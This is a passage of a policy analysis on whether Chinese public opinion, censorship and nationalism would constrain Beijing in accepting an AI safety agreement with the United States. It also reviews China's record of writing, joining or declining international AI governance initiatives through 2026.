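In Li and Chen's study, backing down raised disapproval by 14 points among people aged 30 or over but by only 4.9 points among younger people, the group that had received patriotic education. If that education made people quicker to punish a concession, the younger group should have been more critical. Li and Chen, who date patriotic education to around 1994, suggest that it had made the young less critical of the government. But people of different ages differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of the effect of schooling.

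In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), a team led by the economist Davide Cantoni found a better way to isolate the effect of schooling. China introduced a new high school curriculum between 2004 and 2010, and some provinces adopted it several years before others. The team surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had started high school just before their province changed its textbooks with those who had started just after. They used students from provinces that had not changed textbooks in the same years to estimate how much attitudes would have shifted anyway.

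The new textbooks often changed students' views in the way the government wanted, so students were not just repeating the material in exams. Those who had used the textbooks thought better of China's system of government, had different views about democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed. The study covers students at one of China's most selective universities and a reform that came more than ten years after the lessons on national humiliation, so it cannot show what effect those lessons had.

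Schooling may therefore raise the penalty for yielding, A, because lessons about the unequal treaties teach people to watch for surrender. It may also lower A, because people who are taught that the Party governs well learn to believe officials who say that an agreement is not a surrender. The age difference in Li and Chen's results suggests that the second effect could be stronger, at least for military threats.

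### From disapproval to danger

Chinese respondents may hide their views. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, concludes that surveys probably exaggerate support for the government and that researchers struggle to find representative samples. Li and Chen's volunteers, recruited from an online panel, were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. Still, about 41% of respondents in the first two rounds were willing to say they disapproved of what the government did in the hypothetical story.

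Fear of criticizing the government may distort experiments and polls in opposite directions. If a quarter of those who disapprove hide it, whichever story they read, an experiment would show a true 16-point rise in disapproval as 12 points and understate the penalty for backing down. Polls may overstate how hawkish people are, because it is safe in China to tell a pollster that America is a threat and that Beijing should retaliate.

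Even honest disapproval threatens a leader only if people act on it. In the third round, Li and Chen asked 2,063 people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with China's foreign policy. About 40% said they would do nothing, 17% would complain on social media, and 11% would complain to the government. Only 2% mentioned protest, and the Chinese phrase the paper quotes for this, *tichu kangyi*, can also mean lodging a formal objection.

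The people with more power over Xi may care less about a retreat. Backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among Party members and by 11 points among everyone else. Li and Chen still argue that leaders should take notice, because half of the Party members with degrees said they would express their dissatisfaction. They write that most of this group chose official channels, but in their table 82 would complain to the government, 88 would complain on social media and 70 would talk to friends. In any case, Party members with degrees who answer online surveys are a poor proxy for Politburo members.

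Defiance does not seem to win the government much lasting support either. Yue compared surveys from before and after the outbreak of the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, and did the same for the trade war. Anti-foreign feeling rose moderately, but general support for the government did not change. If a fight with the United States does not make Xi more popular, he gives up little support at home by ending one.

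### An experiment on an AI agreement

Researchers could test the claim about AI quite directly. Every respondent would read about the same agreement, for example a promise by both countries to test their strongest models for biological weapons risks before release. Only the origin would differ:

1. China proposed the agreement and the United States accepted.
2. The two governments drafted it together and announced it on the same day.
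3. The United States proposed it and China accepted.
4. The United States proposed it and threatened new chip restrictions, and China accepted.

A fifth group would read that China refused the American proposal. Researchers would need this group to tell whether people who dislike an agreement would prefer no agreement at all. All participants would then say whether they approved of the government's decision and whether China had given in to pressure. Answers to the second question would measure p, the chance that people see the agreement as yielding, which researchers had to guess in earlier experiments.

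If approval fell only in the fourth group, Washington could avoid most of the problem by not making threats. If it also fell in the third, the proposal would need another sponsor. Equal approval in all four groups would suggest that the Chinese public is not much of an obstacle. Reliably detecting a 6-point difference would require about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 in all, roughly as many as Li and Chen surveyed.

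People might also dislike an American proposal because they expect Washington to cheat. To separate this mistrust from wounded pride, researchers could tell a random half of each group that both countries had agreed on a reliable way to check compliance. If that removed the gap in support between Chinese and American proposals, the problem would be mistrust. Researchers could also randomly replace the tests with a freeze that kept the United States ahead. If people rejected the freeze even when China had proposed it, they would be objecting to the material disadvantage for China.

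In practice the government would also explain its decision, so some of the participants who read about an American proposal should see a state media article defending that decision. The experiment would then show how much of the damage propaganda can repair. Repeating it with officials would be even more useful, but they are much harder to recruit and have more to lose from answering honestly.

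## Data on online nationalism and censorship

When Li and Chen asked people in China what they would do if foreign policy displeased them, more said they would complain on social media than to the government. Public anger over an AI agreement with Washington would probably appear first on platforms where the government can delete posts. Researchers disagree about whether online nationalism limits what Beijing can do or mostly serves Beijing's interests.

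### How much it costs to quieten people

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Chinese government let crowds besiege the American embassy in Beijing for days. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. This time the authorities prevented street protests and released the crew after 11 days in return for a letter saying Washington was "very sorry".

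Weiss compared crises between China and the United States and found that Beijing's handling of anti-American protests affected how determined Washington thought Beijing was. Allowing a protest signals that Beijing cannot easily concede. Stopping one shows foreigners that Beijing will spend political capital at home for the sake of cooperation, according to ChinaFile's summary of her 2014 book, *Powerful Patriots*. In a 2014 interview with The Diplomat (*Jessica Chen Weiss*), she challenged the common belief that the Party can take up nationalism and drop it at will.

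James Reilly argues in *Strong Society, Smart State* (2012), a study of China's policy towards Japan, that the government gives some ground while people are angry, then uses propaganda and policing to calm them and returns to roughly its old policy. Others think much of the anger is manufactured. The artist Ai Weiwei has said that anyone who opposes the United States and Japan online belongs to the "50 cents army", the nickname for people the government supposedly pays to post.

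Much of this disagreement is about the burden of quietening the public, which can be called C. A leader who wants an agreement can accept the expected penalty, pA, or take on C to reduce p, the chance that people see the agreement as yielding. In the earlier example, the agreement is worth 4 on its merits and A is 10. At p = 0.6 the expected penalty is 6, so Beijing refuses. If censors and propagandists can reduce p to 0.2 with C = 1, the total falls to 1 + 2 = 3 and Beijing accepts. But if officials have spent months encouraging public anger, C may be 3. The total is then 5, and Beijing refuses again.

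Weiss's argument implies that C is high once people are protesting in the streets, while Reilly's implies that it is moderate and falls if the government waits. If officials are manufacturing the anger, C is close to zero because they only have to stop.

### What the censors delete

The best-known measurements of Chinese censorship come from *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). The researchers downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could reach them, then checked back repeatedly and found that about 13% had disappeared. They sorted the posts into 85 topic areas and found 87 sudden surges of discussion during six months of 2011. For each surge, they subtracted the share of posts that censors deleted at other times from the share deleted during the surge.

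The difference averaged 27 percentage points when the surge concerned a protest or something else that could bring people together offline, compared with −1 point for government policies and −4 for other news. Censors deleted about 80% of posts about three events with that potential, including the arrest of Ai Weiwei, whether the posts supported or attacked the state. They deleted only about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, again regardless of the writer's opinion. One deleted post praised official efforts to protect people whose homes faced demolition and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou.

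Censorship of calls to protest can also cover nationalist posts, such as a call to march on a foreign embassy. King and colleagues counted nationalist topics that had led to protests before as capable of doing so again. News about foreign affairs was not sensitive in itself, since surges in posts about the American intervention in Libya and Iran's nuclear programme were among the least censored. On this evidence, censors would let people complain about an AI agreement with Washington but delete posts proposing a demonstration. They could do so quickly, as most deletions came within a day of the original post.

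Other researchers doubt that censors are so tolerant of criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the result to take account of campaigns in which the government asks the public to comment on policy. Officials have reason to leave up criticism they invited, so their tolerance of it is a poor guide to how they treat unsolicited criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with scholars' argument that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

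The two explanations make different predictions about posts on an AI agreement. If censors care only about crowds, a post that calls the agreement a new unequal treaty but doesn't suggest any action should survive. If they care about legitimacy, they should delete it, since the Party's claim to rule rests partly on having ended national humiliation. Under either explanation, Beijing could remove the posts that worried it most. The 2011 data also predate Xi's rule, and internet controls have tightened since. Deletion counts cannot show how resentful people remain after their posts disappear.

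### Who writes the anti-foreign posts

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. Workers had been sending the office copies of their posts to show they had done their assignments. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of these posts for their 2017 paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Government agencies had written more than 99% of them, and the researchers found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents, or any other fee, per post.

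The researchers read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that taunted foreign countries. Across the whole collection, they estimated that about 80% of posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and that 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. Workers might have reported only their most respectable efforts, so the researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 accounts that appeared in the emails. A sample of 500 of these posts also contained no taunts.

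Internet users have a different picture of what government posters write. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50-cent army, and found that 29% of the posts taunted foreign countries. Many of the accused were probably sincere nationalists. Chinese internet users call people who defend the government without pay "bring your own grain" posters.

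A sample of 200 cannot rule out a small amount of official taunting. If 1.5% of the posts were taunts, such a sample would still contain none about one time in twenty. The researchers did find a few when they searched the rest. They estimated that the government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013, and 1.5% of that would be nearly 7 million. The national estimate is itself rough, because it assumes that officials elsewhere post about as much per internet user as officials in Zhanggong. About 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, or roughly one in 380. (The published figure of one in 178 appears to include posts on government sites.)

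These numbers are strong evidence that hired posters do not write most of the angry anti-American posts online, but weaker evidence that the anger is spontaneous. A district office had little reason to argue with foreigners, and the researchers warn that other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may run their own operations. The state also encourages nationalism openly through schoolbooks and state television, which a count of secret posts leaves out.

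The emails are more useful as a guide to how officials would handle a backlash. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported creating hundreds of posts about local economic development and Xi's "China Dream". If an AI agreement made people angry, officials might not defend it. They could instead flood the internet with cheerful posts and wait for the anger to pass, which would take little effort and avoid repeating the accusation that China had given in.

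### When nationalists turned on Beijing

The most direct evidence that nationalism can hurt the Chinese government comes from its dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. In August 2012, Japan detained and deported activists who had landed there to assert China's claim. In September, the Japanese government bought three of the islands from a private owner. *Real-world Islands in a Social Media Sea* (Cairns and Carlson, 2016) uses a University of Hong Kong collection of Weibo posts to measure what people wrote during those two months and how much of it censors removed.

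They found that users aimed much of their harshest abuse at their own government instead of Japan. Censorship was high for most of the dispute but plummeted on 18 August, the day on which anger at Beijing peaked. If protecting the government from embarrassment had been the censors' main aim, they would have worked hardest that day. Cairns and Carlson suggest three possible explanations, and each has a different implication for AI talks:

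| Why censors may have let people attack Beijing | What it would imply for an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| To show Japan that a concession would be costly at home (audience costs) | An outburst during talks would be partly a message to Washington, and Beijing could end it once it had a deal |
| To let people vent online instead of in the streets (safety valve) | Officials fear the anger but think they can contain it |
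| Because officials shared the anger (elite identification) | Some of the people able to hurt a leader would oppose the deal themselves |

The fall in censorship is consistent with all three explanations. If it was meant as a safety valve for public anger, it worked badly, because anti-Japanese protests broke out in several cities the next day. The third explanation would worry a Chinese leader most, since he can silence Weibo users more easily than he can stop officials from thinking he is weak.

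Anti-Japanese protests then spread widely. Wallace and Weiss recorded 377 of them in 208 of 287 Chinese cities, according to the abstract reproduced by the Rising Powers Initiative. They argue that both citizens' readiness to protest and local officials' fear of instability affected where protests took place. Neither an order from Beijing nor popular anger alone would explain the pattern. The police stopped the protests soon after they peaked on 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's 1931 invasion of Manchuria. The protests did not resume, even though Beijing had not recovered the islands.

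Online nationalists turned on the government again in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Foreign Ministry had warned that the military would "not sit idly by", and Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, had suggested that Chinese aircraft could obstruct her plane. When she landed safely, many Weibo users mocked the government for bluffing. Censors removed some of the mockery, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said she was confident that Chinese people were rational in their patriotism. The military began large exercises around Taiwan.

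The complaint in 2022 was about a threat that was not carried out, which is the kind of audience cost Fearon describes. Officials and commentators had largely created the expectation that they then disappointed. An AI agreement would carry less of this risk if Beijing had not first promised to resist it. The exercises also show that deleting posts may not be enough. Beijing would probably have held some anyway to deter Washington and Taipei, but they also let it show strength to people at home. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a government that has just signed a limit on AI.

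### The tariff fight of April 2025

On 9 April 2025, when American tariffs of 104% on Chinese goods took effect, Weibo blocked most searches and hashtags containing "tariff" or "104". The state broadcaster CCTV started a hashtag about the United States having a trade war and an egg shortage, which became one of the most viewed on the platform, according to *China censors some tariff-related content on social media* (2025), a Reuters report in Deccan Herald. WeChat, China's main messaging app, took down many posts in which Chinese companies described how the tariffs were hurting them.

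Index on Censorship's *Tariffs and tight control* (2025) adds that platforms gave extra visibility to posts recommending Chinese alternatives to American goods. It describes online nationalism as partly organic and very profitable, with patriotic influencers able to earn millions from advertising and merchandise. The authorities tolerate this business within limits. Some of what looks like official propaganda is therefore commercial, and its producers have a reason to continue after officials would like them to stop.

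Stock market investors in China and Hong Kong had panicked that week, but Global Voices' *China is not panicking over US President Donald Trump's tariff war* (2025) found the mood on Chinese social media relatively calm. Searches for the subject returned an error message, so an observer could hardly tell whether the calm was real. These reports also rest on searches for particular words and a review of some deleted posts. Unlike the 2011 study, they don't estimate what share of posts the censors removed, or whether hostile posts about Washington survived more often than worried posts about jobs.

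Yue's surveys showed that defiance becomes less popular when people worry about the economy. By deleting companies' complaints and promoting jokes about American eggs, the authorities hid the economic harm of standing firm. This helped them while they were retaliating, but it also left people with less reason to welcome a compromise. A month later in Geneva, the government still agreed to cancel most of the new tariffs. It could present that deal as mutual, so the episode doesn't show how well censorship would protect a deal that looked one-sided.

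### Pride in Huawei and DeepSeek

Online reactions to Chinese technology are hard to classify as official or spontaneous. Weibo users had mixed reactions to Huawei's "spare tyre" letter in 2019. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023, the Huawei executive Richard Yu's frequent boast, "far ahead", became a catchphrase that admirers used sincerely and sceptics used to mock the company. Propaganda offices rarely mock their own side, so at least part of the conversation was spontaneous. But the phrase came from Huawei's marketing, and state media had celebrated the phone.

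DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The same day, state television showed its founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Wider excitement followed several days later. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek might be an achievement that mattered to the nation's destiny. A forged, modest reply in Liang's name also spread widely. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Beijing had not arranged the sell-off, and seeing American investors alarmed probably raised Chinese users' national pride more than any slogan did.

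The order of events suggests that officials joined and amplified public pride they had not created. A firmer answer would require data like Cairns and Carlson's, with the time of each post and a record of deletions. Researchers could then check whether ordinary users showed excitement before or after state media did, and whether sceptical posts disappeared faster than proud ones.

Censorship may have skewed the online evidence of Chinese public opinion on American AI. Yaqiu Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island". This makes people who would welcome more openness to American AI harder to find online than people who are proud of doing without it. Diplomats who cite Weibo as proof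 that the public insists on technological independence are relying on what remains after censorship.

### An AI debate without independent pressure

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, expects Beijing to enter AI talks with a more unified position than Washington. She argues that courts, companies, journalists and campaign groups in the United States push AI policy in different directions. In China, experts can advise and citizens can complain, but she says they form no "independent centers of pressure" that could shape policy outside the state's control.

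Wang's evidence is mostly about what happens to critics. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. The authorities also barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale. Because of such cases, Wang distrusts a KPMG survey in which 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

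If Wang is right, a Chinese negotiator who claims that the public would never accept a concession deserves some scepticism. But she is explaining why few people in China openly resist AI, and she does not discuss nationalists who might resist a limit on it. The government has crushed independent labour and rights groups while letting patriotic influencers prosper, so the people missing from China's debate are disproportionately those who might have supported an AI safety agreement. Beijing would face little organised pressure for or against signing one.

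People inside the state can disagree even without pressure from outside it. The leadership overruled the military over Iran in 1997, and more recently the big internet companies over Nvidia chips, and both disputes arose without a campaign group. These cases support Wang's view of who decides, but Beijing's negotiating position may still be a compromise among interests that foreigners cannot see.

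Wang also notes that some worries about AI do circulate, especially when people present them as a matter of responsible governance. People widely discussed a Chinese court's ruling that replacing an employee with AI was not lawful grounds for firing him. Before signing an agreement, Beijing could allow similar discussion of the dangers of advanced AI, so that the limit appeared to answer a Chinese concern. American negotiators could look for this, and by Weiss's logic it would also be a good sign if censors began to restrict attacks on American AI policy. If state accounts promoted those attacks during the talks, Beijing would be making it harder for itself to back down, either because it did not expect to sign or because it wanted larger concessions.

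## The record of AI governance initiatives China wrote, joined or declined

Beijing's choices on earlier international AI texts are more direct evidence of which agreements it would accept than its censorship is. If China's leaders are anxious not to appear to follow Washington, they should prefer writing such texts to joining the ones other countries write.

Of the 13 initiatives below, China wrote five:

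| Date | Initiative | Author or host | China's choice | US choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Global Data Security Initiative | China | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| February 2023 | Call to Action, military-AI summit in The Hague | Netherlands, with South Korea | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | Political declaration on military AI | United States | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
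| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | United Kingdom | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Co-sponsored | Wrote it |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | China | Wrote it | Supported |
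| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, military-AI summit in Seoul | South Korea | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | France, with India | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, military-AI summit in A Coruña | Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
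| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Wrote it, ratified in November 2026 | Not a member |

China accepted four of the eight texts that others wrote. The United States accepted five of the 11 that it did not write, and only one of China's five. The comparison is rough, because some of the Chinese texts were announcements that nobody had to sign. Still, China does not look unusually reluctant to join initiatives that others wrote.

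China wrote some of its texts in response to American moves. In August 2020 the United States expanded its Clean Network programme, which aimed to keep Chinese companies out of American telecommunications networks, app stores and cloud services. A month later China announced the Global Data Security Initiative, which asked companies not to build backdoors into their products and governments not to conduct mass surveillance of other countries' citizens. China released the 2025 Action Plan three days after the Trump administration published its AI plan.

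### What separates the accepted texts from the others

China accepted three of the four foreign civilian texts but only one of the four military ones, so military content helps explain its choices. A dislike of binding rules cannot explain them, because none of the eight texts was legally binding.

The exception, the American political declaration on military AI, is also the closest thing to a test of whether American authorship matters. Washington presented it in February 2023 at the summit in The Hague. China endorsed the summit's own Call to Action but not the declaration, though both were voluntary and covered the same subject. China and the United States both signed the Call to Action less than two weeks after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. (One news report, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, omits China from the endorsers, but *The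 Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, lists both powers.) The American text was more specific, with provisions for legal reviews of weapons, oversight by senior officials and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Chinese officers who value secrecy could have disliked those clauses regardless of who wrote them.

China's refusals at later military summits suggest that it objected more to the content of the texts than to who wrote them. It declined the Seoul text, which South Korea had written. It also declined the A Coruña text, but fear of appearing to obey Washington can hardly explain that refusal, because Washington declined the text too. According to Dawn, the A Coruña principles asked governments to affirm human responsibility for AI weapons and to share information on how they oversee them "where consistent with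 national security". Having nuclear weapons did not rule out support, since the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Britain, France and Pakistan among 45 supporters. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between Washington and its European allies made some other governments hesitate.

The Seoul blueprint also asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China declined it in September 2024, but two months later Xi accepted that principle in a meeting with President Biden. If Xi's main fear had been appearing to yield to Washington, he should have found the South Korean text easier to accept. Perhaps Beijing objected to something else in the blueprint, or preferred to settle a nuclear question with the other superpower as an equal. In 2025, every nuclear-armed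 state, including China, either abstained on or voted against a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

The number of other signatories seems to matter less to Beijing than one might expect. China supported the Bletchley declaration, which 28 countries backed, and the American UN resolution, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. This broad support made both easy to present as a global consensus. But China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, even though India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria did. That statement went further than Bletchley by committing governments to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Beijing may have objected to such a specific commitment, although one case is weak evidence for that.

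China's co-sponsorship of the American resolution is the clearest counterexample to the claim that it prefers writing its own initiatives to joining those of others. The resolution covered only civilian AI, and China gave up almost nothing by supporting it. Four months later Washington supported China's resolution, so each government could treat its support as part of an exchange.

A small embarrassment can decide whether Beijing joins these texts, because the material cost, K, is close to zero and the benefit, B, is small. If a text is worth 1 to Beijing and has no material cost, an expected penalty of 2 is enough to make it refuse. Beijing's refusal to join the American military declaration is therefore weak evidence of a large audience cost. By the same reasoning, Beijing must have expected very little trouble at home when it joined the American resolution. Neither choice is much evidence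 of how Beijing would treat an agreement that would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model.

### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He had given the Politburo a similar list in April 2025, so the concern was not meant only for foreign visitors.

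Xi followed his sentence about human control with a condition, asking countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" when they deal with AI and saying that no government should rank its own security above everyone else's. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the sentence on human control but leaves out the condition that follows, so someone who read only that memo would miss what Xi objects to. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and its memo collects encouraging statements.

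Thorbecke (2026) reads the two sentences together in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. Washington has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and she thinks Chinese officials fear it will use AI safety the same way. Her reading is plausible, but Xi named no country. His only reference to the United States was a friendly mention of the 1956 workshop in New Hampshire where scientists first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence.

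Xi also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", referring to the exclusion of developing countries from the technology. Chinese listeners could easily connect the phrase to their own history, but Xi presented China as a provider of help instead of a victim.

Fearon's theory suggests that the speech would make it harder for Xi to accept a limit that applied to China alone, because he had publicly opposed placing one country's security above others'. He could still present a mutual promise to prevent loss of control as his own proposal. The speech is less helpful to anyone who wants a freeze, because Xi also called AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and asked countries to seize it.

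When Xi listed China's contributions to AI governance, he mentioned only Chinese initiatives. He left out Bletchley, the Paris statement and the American resolution, although China had backed all three. He evidently prefers to present China as an author of initiatives, even though it also joins those of other countries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious item on Xi's list was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before Xi spoke. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members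 after eight more joined. The United States, Canada and western European countries are not among them.

By November 2026 the organisation had 38 founding members but was still being set up. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and three days later Xinhua reported that, according to the Foreign Ministry, China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

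Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviewed the agreement article by article. It restricts the organisation to civilian AI. The organisation's functions include training, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks jointly, but the functions he lists do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what they build.

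China has no formal veto in the arrangement he describes. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a decision. With only three members, two would be a quorum. As founder and host, China will probably have more influence than its single vote gives it.

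An AI limit set by this organisation would hardly look like submission to Washington, so p would be very low. But it would not bind the American companies that build the strongest models. Although any country may apply to join, an American president who accepted rules made in Shanghai would be accused of yielding, just as Xi supposedly fears he would be.

### Loss of control and misuse in the texts

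Chinese and Western texts describe the dangers of AI in partly similar terms. The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or by failing to do what humans intend. It is particularly concerned about cyberattacks and biotechnology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published two weeks earlier, calls for testing based on a system's level of risk and says that AI must remain under human control. It mentions misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals but doesn't single out biological weapons or the most capable models.

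The Chinese text also describes a second kind of misuse, by governments and their companies. It opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, as well as technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold others back. Washington would see much of this as criticism of its export controls and alliances. An agreement that used only the passages on human control would leave out what Beijing probably wanted most from the document.

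Beijing was already using the language of control four months before the British hosted the Bletchley summit. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. Ambassadors have some freedom to use vivid language, but three years later Xi himself was warning of loss of control.

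The 2024 UN resolutions contain much less about such dangers. The American one is about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one is about helping poorer countries obtain and use AI. The Chinese resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, an idea repeated in WAICO's founding agreement. A diplomat can read that call as a mild complaint about export controls, but Washington supported the Chinese resolution.

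Western interest in catastrophic risk has been uneven. The 2025 Paris statement said little about it, and Washington still refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that winning the AI race was the priority and that worries about safety were a hindrance, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). At the New Delhi summit a year later, American officials promoted the "dominance" of American chips and software. Xi's sentence on loss of control in July 2026 was stronger than anything in the Paris statement. But none of the Chinese or Western texts in the table includes a way for one country to check what another's laboratories are doing.

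### Why China writes its own texts

China wrote most of its AI governance initiatives, as best as can be explained, to gain influence among developing countries. In Shanghai Xi promised these countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. The state newspaper Economic Daily justified China's quick ratification of WAICO by saying that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. An expert at the conference told Fortune (2026) that Xi was presenting China as a reliable partner that would not let America monopolise AI.

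The strategy has had some success. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but 29 governments signed the WAICO agreement two months later. He is probably still right that few developing countries want to choose a side. Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal belong to WAICO and also endorsed the A Coruña text that China declined.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) emphasise commerce in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, arguing that Chinese rules will lower barriers for Chinese companies that export AI models and raise costs for American ones. Some details support this. WAICO will match suppliers with buyers and coordinate technical standards. The 2025 Action Plan calls for a unified standard for computing power, according to Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.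 Huawei also displayed its latest AI computing system at the conference where Xi spoke. However, the argument is still a forecast, because WAICO has yet to issue any standards. Commercial motives also don't explain why China avoids texts on military AI, which have little effect on exports of chatbots.

CEIAS, a European research institute critical of Beijing, expects the influence to work more slowly. An organisation that trains officials and brings governments together can change what they consider normal, even if its declarations achieve nothing. If Beijing wants this, it has a reason to prefer its own institution whatever Washington does.

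The fear of appearing to submit therefore explains less of this record than the list of Chinese initiatives first suggests. It fits China's choice in The Hague in February 2023 and Xi's silence about the foreign texts he had accepted, but not China's support for the American resolution or its refusal of texts that South Korea and Spain had written. The motives also overlap, because China appeals to other developing countries partly by not taking orders from Washington. A concession that looked like obedience could weaken Beijing's standing with them even if nobody in China complained.

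A more direct test of Beijing's fear of submission would be a UN text that combined Xi's own words on loss of control with one specific duty for both China and the United States, such as testing their strongest models before release. If Beijing rejected the text when the United States proposed it but accepted it from Brazil or Kenya, that fear would be the most likely explanation.

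## What Chinese state media and scholars demanded before the 2026 AI talks

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, the first since 2024. The Chinese government published hardly any terms for them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in Foreign Policy on 31 August that it had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda", so Americans had proposed many of the topics. State media and scholars said more, but the most specific demands came from sources that the government could easily disown.

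Xi's own statements were general. In July, according to MIRI, he asked for a "consensus-based" framework for governing AI. He set no conditions for talks with the United States. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A few days after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governance (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

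The ministries used sharper language when responding to Americans. After Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and AI hegemonism. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for control over the pace of frontier AI. Two days later, Guo condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). Neither ministry said what Washington would have to do to satisfy it.

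### The post of 30 August

The most detailed official-sounding terms came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. It published *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", less than four weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. A month earlier, Chinese officials were still trying to learn what the talks would cover, partly to decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

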